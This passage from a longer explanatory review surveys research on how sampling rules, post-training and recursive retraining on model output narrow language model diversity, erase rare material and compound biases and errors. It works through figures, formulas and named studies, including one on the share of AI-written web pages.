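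In story generation, the researchers found valid tokens far down the ranking, mixed with invalid ones, so no cutoff could separate the two. They then sampled the first two tokens only from those that a judging model had labeled valid. This gave an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best setting that kept at least 80 percent of output valid. The scores varied by 0.12 to 0.15 around each average, so they are weak evidence about which of the three rules is best. Researchers also still dispute the benefits of min-p.

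*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much higher temperatures on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, computing a Vendi score over only the responses that came close to the model's usual quality. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3, with a top-k of 20, increased the score for open-ended chat from 2.41 to 3.46 but lowered it for creative writing from 5.25 to 0.44. A single acceptable story would score 1, so an average of 0.44 suggests that for most prompts no story was good enough to count.

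### Words that sampling rules put out of reach

To test how truncation affects vocabulary, Awad and colleagues randomly chose 100 fairly uncommon English words, such as "crimson", "dubious" and "folly". For each word, they found ten passages containing it in books published before 1919, gave a model the 256 tokens before the word, and checked whether the sampling rules would allow the word to come next. A word made of several tokens counts as allowed only if the rules allow every token. The Word Coverage Score is the share of the 1,000 cases in which the word is allowed.

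| Model | Settings | Word Coverage Score | Words unreachable in all ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9 | 0.230 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 0.144 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 0.173 | 22% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | Temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 0.059 | 57% |

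Awad and colleagues call the words in the last column "erased", which is too strong. Testing more passages could only lower these percentages, and a model that can't use "folly" in one sentence may still be able to use a good synonym. Truncation would also remove some words even if the model predicted human writing perfectly. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.9 could then exclude up to a tenth of the tokens people wrote, mainly rare words like the ones in this test. The scores are good evidence that ordinary settings exclude many apt but uncommon words, but they don't measure how much variety a typical page loses.

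The two Gemma models share a tokenizer and sampling settings, so the drop from 0.173 to 0.059 must come from post-training. This drop is much larger than the average across all matched pairs and settings, where the score fell from 0.290 for base models to 0.277 for post-trained ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the score rose after post-training.

### The number of plausible next steps

Sampling rules have little to work with when one token already has nearly all the probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how often this happens with the branching factor, an effective number of choices per token:

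branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the complete response and N is its length in tokens. Over ten tokens, a factor of 2.4 gives about 6,300 effective continuations, while 1.2 gives about six.

The base models tested usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions. At the start of a response, post-training could cut the factor even more, from 12 to 1.2. The training stage that reduced it most varied between models, as it did between the two lines of Olmo 3. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the factor by 42 percent and preference optimization by 21 percent, but in the 13-billion version the reductions were 15 and 26 percent.

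The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. The factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. The decline therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own output, and post-training mainly sets the factor's starting level.

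A low branching factor may explain why sampling settings often have little effect on post-trained models. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removing the top-p limit lowered the Llama 3 70B base model's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from 78.0 to 63.5 percent, but lowered its post-trained version's accuracy only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent. Smaller models were less stable. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 63.0 to 50.5 percent, so these settings can still matter after post-training.

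A few words can be enough to start narrowing a model's output. In another experiment, a small post-trained model supplied single words wherever the 70B base model was uncertain, mostly near the beginning of the output, and the base model's branching factor soon dropped. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training steers a model toward less varied text that the base model could already produce. If so, a different prompt might steer it toward more varied text.

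### Verbalized sampling

For some models, the prompt is the only control available. Geng and colleagues note that users can't change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing, also designed a prompting method, verbalized sampling, to counteract it. When asked for a joke about coffee, a narrowed model keeps returning its most probable joke. With verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for several jokes, usually five, with a probability for each. The most probable response to that request is a varied list, so even a model that always gives its most probable response produces some variety. A program can then pick one joke from the list at random, either with equal chances or using the stated probabilities. To get less probable jokes, the user can ask only for those with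 a probability below, say, 0.10.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised semantic diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompts. In poems by Tulu 3 70B, an open model with published checkpoints, ordinary prompts kept 23.8 percent of the base model's diversity after preference optimization, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8 percent. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones. The standard version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models.

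Much of the gain may come from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. People rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list without probabilities produced nearly all of the improvement. Later comparisons are less favorable to asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many right answers and allowed up to 100 answers to each. GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities, but asking for probabilities slightly helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

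Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, where earlier work had collected about 8 to 32. Lists worked less well for stories because only a few long responses fit in one list and separate lists tend to repeat one another.

Very small models may be unable to use the format. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested the published prompt on 100 target distributions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For 46 of them, every probability in the list was zero, and for another 14, the list contained only impossible outcomes. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also found that simple changes to prompts and sampling settings were not enough to fix the lack of variety in book reviews and code.

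### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model may state the right probabilities and still fail to follow them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a number from 1 to 5, with every number equally likely. It gave the same number in 94.3 percent of the calls. Other requests for a random choice also produced skewed results. The number 7 made up 97 percent of choices from 1 to 10, 42 made up 78 percent of choices from 1 to 100, and heads made up 85 percent of coin flips.

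When told to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, GPT-4o answered A in every call. Raising the temperature could not have fixed this kind of failure, because on some prompts the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. Temperature divides that difference, and a 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The temperature would therefore have to be at least 14/0.85, or about 16.5, but the highest setting available was 2.

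Jang and colleagues tried eight ways of asking a model for one answer at a time, including step-by-step instructions for drawing a random number. The average total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to match the target distribution, was between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one response, the distance fell to 0.03, but the prompt included the target, so the model had to do little more than repeat it.

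Their survey experiment is a fairer test, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and asked GPT-4o to answer each as 100 different people, described by age, sex, race, education, income and party. The combined answers were an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking it once for the population's distribution of answers reduced this to 0.22.

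In a smaller set of repeated calls, 57 percent of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer all 50 times. Each description fits many people who disagree with one another, and the simulated survey loses that disagreement, although such consistency would be reasonable for one real person. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found the same problem in panels of up to 500 simulated respondents. When the models had to choose answers, no simulated respondent chose 66 of the 128 options. Two of five models produced no respondents who had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1 percent of real respondents. When the models gave probabilities instead, every option received some probability, but this is almost guaranteed because any number above zero counts.

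Post-training again seems to be largely responsible. In three model families, Jang and colleagues found that base models were on average about 0.2 away from a stated target, while their instruction-tuned versions were 0.34 to 0.54 away. For studies that need separate simulated respondents, they suggest varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. This reduced the distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36, but it was still less accurate than asking for the distribution directly. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

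### Leaving the choice to a random number generator

If a model can list options but not choose among them at random, other software can make the choice. In Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, the model first identifies the decisions to make, such as a story's setting and main character. It lists options for the first decision, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far. With Claude Opus 4.8, this method gave a Vendi score of 10.61 on open-ended chat. When the model had to pick "at random" from its own lists, it favored options near the middle and the score fell to 5.34.

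The generator gives every option on a list the same chance, which is useful for brainstorming but not for reproducing a population. If the model listed the five opinions of the novel, the satire reading would appear 20 percent of the time, up from 3 percent in the flattened model. Matching the corpus would require weighted draws, and without data the weights would have to come from the model's stated probabilities.

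Those probabilities can differ greatly between models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely various travelers were to choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. Each model's top choices stabilized after a few repeated requests, but different models gave very different answers. Among Llama models of different sizes, agreement on the five most likely destinations was below 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the model's size altered the distribution more than changing the traveler or the context. The models can't all be right, so a model's consistency doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

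## How retraining on model output removes rare material

Published model output can end up in the training data of later models. Developers also generate training text deliberately, such as the reasoning traces used to train Olmo 3's Think models. A retraining round is generating text with one model and training the next model on it. Over many rounds, this can lead to model collapse, in which models progressively lose the original distribution, starting with rare material.

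### How chance removes rare categories

Some loss occurs even if every model is perfect. Suppose each model reproduces the proportions of its training data exactly, and its training set consists only of n texts sampled from the previous model. A category with share p is missing from all n texts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

In a sample of 200 texts, a category with a 1 percent share has a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of vanishing in the first round. The next model then assigns it a probability of zero, so it can't return without new data. If the category survives, its share has usually changed by chance, and the next round starts from the new share.

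*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this continues until only one category is left. The chance that a given category survives equals its original share, so resampling does not favor common opinions on average, though it still eliminates variety. In the corpus of book reviews, the satire reading would have a 97 percent chance of disappearing and a 3 percent chance of becoming the only opinion.

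To see how fast variety falls, let D be the chance that two randomly drawn texts belong to different categories, which is one minus the collision probability. Draw two texts from the new training set, with replacement. With probability 1/n they are the same text and can't differ. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old distribution and differ with probability D. Therefore

average D after one round = (1 − 1/n) × D before it

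With 200 texts, each round removes half a percent of the remaining diversity on average, which leaves about 61 percent after 100 rounds.

| Rounds | Chance that the 1 percent category has vanished | Average diversity left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 95% |
| 100 | 96% | 61% |

After ten rounds of retraining, the rare category has probably disappeared, though overall diversity has hardly changed. Larger samples slow the overall decline but don't protect material that is rare relative to the sample size. If each round samples n texts, a text that makes up one part in n of the distribution has about a 37 percent chance of disappearing in a single round, whether n is 200 or 200 million.

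### The same process with a bell curve

In many papers, researchers study a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, instead of categories. In each round, they estimate the mean and variance from n numbers, then draw n new numbers from the curve those estimates define. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted curve's variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the average squared distance between the fitted and original curves grows without limit.

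The variance typically shrinks over repeated rounds, even though the usual estimate of variance is correct on average. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor with an average of 1, but falls and rises of equal percentage don't cancel. A 50 percent fall followed by a 50 percent rise leaves 75 percent of the original variance. After t rounds of n samples each, the typical variance is about e^(−t/(n−1)) of the original, or 60 percent after 100 rounds of 200 samples. The average across chains stays constant because the variance grows in a few of them.

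The mean also drifts, and its average squared drift after t rounds is tσ²/n, where σ² is the original variance. This grows without limit as t increases. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse, point out that this drift, not the vanishing tail, makes the average distance diverge.

Even the drift is smaller in a typical chain than the average across chains suggests, because the few chains with growing variance dominate that average. In a typical chain, the mean settles as the variance approaches zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by its probability in a single chain, since developers can't afford to train many chains and average the results.

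### Errors that more data would not remove

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that can build up over rounds:

- Finite samples can miss rare material, as in the examples above. This error disappears as the sample grows.
- Limited model capacity can prevent a good fit however much data there is. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks may put its highest probability between them, where there is no data.
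- Imperfect training means that the learning procedure itself introduces errors, even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

How developers generate the text also matters. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used decoding methods favor probable text, so even a perfect model would produce too much of what is already common.

Sampling settings can narrow output much faster than chance does. Suppose developers have unlimited data and perfect models but always sample book opinions at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. "Gripping" would rise from 50 percent to 73 percent in the first round, 93 percent in the second and 99.6 percent in the third. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would instead remove the two rarest opinions in the first round and nothing afterward.

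Image generators have a similar problem. Diffusion models create images by gradually removing noise, and they usually stop slightly early to avoid numerical instability. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that the leftover noise moves the output away from the data even if everything else is perfect.

If each round includes a fixed share α of fresh data, the output settles at a blend of increasingly blurred versions of the data, in which broad structure survives much better than fine detail. A share α of the blend is blurred once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on.

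### Early experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested collapse on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, repeated the cycle for several rounds, and ran the whole experiment five times.

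Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower figure means better predictions.

When later rounds used none of the original articles as training targets, perplexity rose. The paper describes the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the paper, report that perplexity eventually levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Keeping a random 10 percent of the original data in every round led to only minor degradation.

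Over the rounds of retraining, the models wrote more text that was highly probable under the first model, but also more that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth round, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases did not help, and perplexity doubled.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of finite samples, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which kept the five most probable partial continuations and so favored common text from the start. However, the prompts in every round came from the real articles, which probably limited how far the models could drift.

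*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) measured variety directly. The researchers ran six rounds of training with a 350-million-parameter model on each of three tasks: summarizing news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. From the second round on, they trained each model only on its predecessor's output.

Researchers measured the variety of words, meanings and grammar, comparing grammar through diagrams of how the words in each sentence depend on one another. Diversity fell consistently over the rounds of retraining, especially in the more creative tasks. A likely reason for the difference is that news summaries have to follow real articles, which kept supplying variety that story prompts did not.

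### Replacing, accumulating and mixing data

Both experiments mainly tested what happens when each model's output replaces the earlier training data. Developers could instead add each batch of output to the data they already have, or mix some fresh human text into each round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, use linear regression to explain the difference between replacement and accumulation. They fit a linear relationship to noisy data, use the fit to generate new data with fresh noise, and repeat.

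With replacement, each round adds a full dose of noise to the errors already there. With accumulation, the data from before round i would, on their own, give the previous fit again. The new batch is scattered around that same fit, so only its noise can move the result. Since the batch makes up 1/i of the data, its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² as large. If E is the first model's error, the average errors after r rounds are

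replacement: E × r

accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r²)

If each round's data replaces the earlier data, the error after 100 rounds is 100 times the original. If the data accumulates instead, the error is 1.63 times the original after 100 rounds and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645) times the original, however many rounds follow.

Keeping the old data helps beyond making the training set larger. If developers discard it but generate enough synthetic data in each round to match the size of the accumulated set, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/r, which reaches 5.2 after 100 rounds and keeps growing slowly.

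By the same reasoning, when the batches of 200 texts accumulate, round i multiplies average diversity by 1 − 1/(200i²) instead of 1 − 1/200. The losses soon become negligible, and average diversity levels off at 99.2 percent of the original. A category in the first batch can become rarer but can't disappear, because that batch stays in the training set.

For mixing, let a be the share of fresh human text, so that two randomly chosen texts both come from the model with probability b = (1 − a)². Only those pairs carry forward the diversity lost in earlier rounds:

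average D after = (1 − 1/n) × [(1 − b) × original D + b × D before]

With 200 texts a round, diversity levels off at 97 percent of the original if a tenth of the text is fresh, and at 80 percent if only a hundredth is. More generally, Borkar (2025) proves in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* that retraining without fresh data ends at a single point, while any steady supply of fresh data, however small, keeps the long-run average equal to the original distribution. Individual rounds still vary around that average, so a rare category can be missing from many of them.

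| Training set in each round | Average diversity after 100 rounds | Chance that a 1 percent category is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The latest 200 model texts | 61% | 96% |
| 200 texts, a tenth of them human | 97% | About 45% |
| All texts so far, starting with 200 human ones | 99% | 13% |

A little fresh text preserves overall diversity much better than it preserves rare categories. Accumulating data preserves both better, but it can't restore anything the first batch lacked.

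### Tests with larger models and mixed data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than by people. Loss on held-out stories rose over the rounds when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed the same or fell when the new data was added to it. Under replacement, making the synthetic dataset larger each round slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

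Average loss can stay stable while rare details disappear. In a companion experiment on images of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The language experiments did not include a similar check for rare words or plots.

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested a harsher mix of human and generated text. At each of six stages, they added a fixed amount of new human text and replaced all the older text with a newly generated version, so the human share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth. They did not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages.

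They also changed the training loss to ignore any token whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.9, because models tend to give their own text higher probabilities than text they have not seen. With this change, models could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance deteriorated. The tests covered factual recall, grammar and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about diversity. In a simulation with a bell curve, setting the threshold too low made the variance grow without limit.

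Many models are trained on one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents them as a network and finds that collapse depends on where a model's data originally comes from. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that wrote the data has stable sources, but it collapses if its data can be traced back to a model without such sources. How the model that wrote a text was trained is therefore more informative than whether the text is synthetic.

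### The dispute over what "model collapse" means

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three define it by the average loss on real data, as any increase, a catastrophic increase, or growth without limit. A fourth is based on how quickly extra data improves a model. The other four describe changes in the output distribution: variance falls toward zero, common types of data vanish or blur together, rare data vanishes, or the output contains things absent from the real data.

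Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result counts as collapse. In one experiment on image generation, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the OPT-125M results don't count as collapse under several of the definitions, including the disappearance of rare data. That is questionable, because the models' output shifted toward text that the first model considered probable, as it would if rare text were disappearing. The shift doesn't prove that rare text was lost, though, since the same models also produced more improbable text.

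They mainly object that full replacement is unrealistic. The web is still available after a company trains a model, and leading companies already have large collections of human text from before chatbots became common. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3.

This is a strong argument about pretraining, which the critique addresses. It applies less well to post-training, where a dataset may consist almost entirely of model output, as the reasoning traces for Olmo 3 Think did. It also doesn't show that accumulation on the web will match the favorable case in the theory, because developers may train on only a sample of the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the average loss seems to stabilize in that case, but that no one has proved it.

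They also argue that collapse would take far too long to matter. In the resampling example, they estimate that the expected time until one category remains is proportional to the sample size n times the entropy of the original distribution. With many categories this is an overestimate, because every text is a copy of one from the round before, and all n texts trace back to a single ancestor after about 2n rounds on average. But with roughly a quadrillion tokens of text available, either estimate gives far more rounds than anyone will ever train.

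That argument is about total collapse, the outcome least relevant to rare material. A category can vanish in one round of retraining while the distribution as a whole is nowhere near collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this. They predict that catastrophic increases in average loss are unlikely but that some rare data will disappear, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

### Selection that undoes the benefit of accumulation

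Developers often filter a model's output before training on it, which can prevent collapse if the filter removes mistakes. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that filtering can have the opposite effect if it compares synthetic data with a narrow reference. In the paper's example, a hospital can't pool data with other hospitals, so it can compare synthetic records only with those of its own patients. It would keep synthetic records that resemble its own patients and discard realistic records of the kinds of patients it seldom sees.

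They prove for bell curves that this kind of selection drives the variance to zero even when all earlier data stays in the training set. Suppose the mean has already reached the filter's target, and each selected batch has half the variance of the accumulated data. The batch added in round i makes up 1/i of the total, so it multiplies the variance by

1 − 0.5/i

These losses shrink over time, but too slowly for the variance to level off. The variance declines as a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. After 100 synthetic batches, about 11 percent of the original variance is left, whereas unfiltered accumulation would preserve nearly all of it.

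Qiao and colleagues propose building a shared reference from several institutions' data without exchanging the raw records, and they report that it reduces the loss of diversity. Their theory may also be relevant to web corpora, because a quality classifier also filters text by comparing it with a reference. The classifier for Olmo 3 used chatbot conversations among its examples of good text, so it might favor some kinds of synthetic text over unusual human writing, but no one has tested this.

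### Rare categories that keep their size but lose their core

Counting how many outputs belong to a rare category can miss part of the damage. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) distinguish a rare category from its core, the most typical examples. In one experiment, they retrained an image generator on pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its reference level.

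The researchers had deliberately added noise to some of the synthetic data. The noise pushed typical bags away from the core of the category, but it also pushed images of other items across the boundary into it, so the total stayed up. Something similar could happen with text if a model kept producing stories labeled as satire that were less and less satirical, but the experiments covered only images and two-dimensional data.

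Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the loss of rare material without running every chain. They trained models for a single round on datasets with different numbers of rare examples and recorded how much rare material each model produced. Probability theory gives the chance of each possible number of rare examples in the next training set, so they could combine those chances with their measurements to calculate the risk of loss over six rounds.

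For nine of the ten model types on the two-dimensional data, the predicted risk that the core would fall below half its original share was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points because the model's behavior changed over the rounds. The method is promising where retraining is expensive, but researchers must know in advance which rare category to watch.

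### How much of the web models have written

The best current estimate of how many web pages contain AI-generated text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training corpora draw on. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages with enough text to analyze contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

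Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and estimated their error rates from labeled texts and pages archived before 2022. The resulting range is narrow, at 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but it depends on those error rates holding for ordinary web pages.

| Type of page | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the sites most central to the web's network of links | 11.6% |
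| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

These figures count pages, including pages that people wrote and AI only edited, so they don't measure the synthetic share of a training corpus. Filtering and deduplication could raise or lower that share, and developers can add older human text. The web currently looks more like accumulation plus new human writing than like replacement.

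About four-fifths of the growth came from less central sites, such as those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Much of a corpus's rare material may come from sites like these. If so, the overall percentage understates how quickly the sources of that material are changing.

### Whether small languages lose material first

In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) argues that retraining is likely to disproportionately harm minority languages and languages whose words take many forms. In one of her examples, taken from earlier machine translation research, systems translating "president" into French produced the masculine *président* more often than the feminine *présidente*, which is a social bias as well as a loss of variety. The feminine plural *présidentes* vanished after repeated training.

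Resampling gives some support to this argument, because a word's chance of vanishing depends on how many times it is expected to appear. A word that occurs once per million tokens would appear about 1,000 times in a corpus of a billion tokens, but in a corpus of a million tokens it would have a 37 percent chance of not appearing, even before any retraining. A similar problem arises in languages with many word forms, since each form is rarer than the word itself.

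The web estimates are some evidence against the claim that small languages are affected first. AI text is about half as common on pages without English as on English-only pages, so English has been exposed to more synthetic data so far. But the non-English figure combines widely spoken languages with very small ones, and it relies on a single detector because the other performed poorly outside English. Small languages could have less synthetic text and still lose more from each round of retraining.

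Vanmassenhove's position paper does not measure whether the loss of rare word forms depends on corpus size. One could test this directly by retraining models on the same proportion of synthetic text in languages with corpora of different sizes, then counting the rare word forms that survive.

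## How biases and errors grow from round to round

Retraining can also strengthen an association, such as the one between nurses and women, or spread a false statement. Chance alone doesn't explain a steady increase, because resampling leaves a group's expected share unchanged, which makes the share a martingale. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) finds the same property in exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes the bell curve.

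Suppose 60 percent of the texts about a profession describe men and 40 percent describe women. After ten rounds with 200 texts each, random sampling gives the share describing men a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a rise to 71 percent in a single chain of models could easily be chance. With 20,000 texts per round, the standard deviation is only about one point. A large, steady increase in a big dataset therefore requires a bias toward one option in every round.

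### Small tilts that compound

Sampling at a temperature below 1 is one such tilt. With two options, it raises the ratio of their shares to the power 1/T. If each model then learns the new shares exactly, the ratio after t rounds is

ratio after t rounds = (original ratio)^((1/T)^t)

The split starts at 60/40, a ratio of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.9, it grows to about 67/33 (a ratio of 1.99) after five rounds, 76/24 (3.20) after ten, and 97/3 after 20. The first round moves the split by only 1.1 points, which a comparison of one model with the next could easily miss. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves more generally that with low-temperature sampling, the model very probably ends up likely to produce only a few outputs. A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect. At 1.1, the split would shrink to 54/46 after ten rounds.

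Low temperature always favors the majority, but a filter can favor the same group whatever its share. Suppose a filter is 5 percent more likely to keep a text about a man than one about a woman. Each round multiplies the ratio of men to women by 1.05, so a 60 percent share for men grows to 71 percent after ten rounds. If men started at 40 percent, the filter would raise their share to 52 percent in ten rounds, while a temperature of 0.9 would reduce it to 24 percent.

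Users can have the same effect as a filter. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn from user queries. If a model serves one group badly, that group may send fewer queries, so the next model has less data about the group's needs.

A third kind of bias comes from the model's own errors, such as a preference from pretraining that carries over into what it learns next. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* compares repeated self-training to iterated learning, a framework cognitive scientists use to study how culture changes as each generation learns from the last.

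Human text limits how much a bias can grow. The table shows the share of texts about men when developers sample at a temperature of 0.9 and the human text stays at 60 percent.

| Training data in each round | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model output only | 76% | 100% |
| One-tenth human text | 69% | 81% |
| One-fifth human text | 65% | 67% |
| Half human text | 61% | 61% |

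A tenth of human text preserved most of the diversity that chance would otherwise have removed, but this association still grew by 21 points.

Accumulating all the data slows the growth much more. The share is 62 percent after ten rounds and still below 66 percent after 100, but it never stops rising. Accumulation keeps random errors bounded, but a tilt has the same direction in every round, so its contributions add up. The batch added in round i contributes in proportion to 1/i, and the sum of these contributions has no upper limit.

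### How a false statement spreads

The same arithmetic applies to facts. If 60 percent of the texts that date a novel give the wrong year, retraining at a temperature of 0.9 raises the error rate to 76 percent after ten rounds. If 40 percent give the wrong year, the rate falls to 24 percent. Low-temperature sampling therefore reduces an error only when the error is less common than the correct answer.

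Models also introduce new errors. Suppose each model gets 1 percent of the correct statements wrong, and later models repeat those mistakes. The share of correct statements after t rounds is 0.99ᵗ, which is 90 percent after ten rounds and 37 percent after 100. If a tenth of each training set is accurate human text, errors level off at about 8 percent. Even without human text, a filter that removes 80 percent of false statements and no true ones would keep errors at about a quarter of 1 percent.

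Such a filter has to recognize errors, and the model that made them may be bad at detecting them. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, and found that all of them rated their own output too favorably. Having the models revise their answers using their own feedback made the text more fluent but increased this bias. Accurate feedback from outside reduced it.

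Errors don't always build up. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) retrained language models on logic expressions, because a program can check them for correctness. Over repeated rounds, the output stayed correct but became less diverse. Fresh data slowed this decline but did not stop it. Logic expressions follow strict rules, though, so a model may stay correct more easily with them than with text about dates and people.

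### When feedback levels off

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people keep adding their own data. In their example, photographs show women in health care who could be doctors or nurses, and the training data labels them "nurse" twice as often as "doctor". A classifier that always picks the more likely answer labels every new photograph "nurse", while one that samples its answers labels two-thirds of them "nurse", so the proportion in the data stays the same.

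In each round, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k. Let δ be the most by which a model's bias can differ from that of its own training data, and let b be the bias that the training data has gained in the long run. Model-labeled examples then have an extra bias of at most b + δ, and human-labeled ones have none. In the worst case,

b = k/(m + k) × (b + δ)

Solving this gives b = kδ/m, so the extra bias in the model's output is at most

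b + δ = (m + k)/m × δ

The limit is five times δ if models label 80 percent of the new examples, and twice δ if they label half. A bias can therefore level off, even over unlimited rounds, as long as people keep labeling some of the new examples and each model reproduces its training data closely.

δ has to cover every round, not just the first. In the temperature example with one-tenth human text, the first round adds 1.1 points and the multiplier is 10, so using the first round's value for δ gives a limit of 11 points. The actual increase is 21 points, because the tilt grows to about 2.4 points per round as the split becomes more uneven.

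Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model in each of three experiments. In the figures below, models labeled or wrote 80 percent of the new data.

- **Dogs.** Half of the images in a classification dataset showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of images that the classifier labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points.
- **Gender.** For activities that the dataset associated with women, about 70 percent of the labels were female. The first model chose "female" 90 percent of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97 percent. Activities associated with men became more male.
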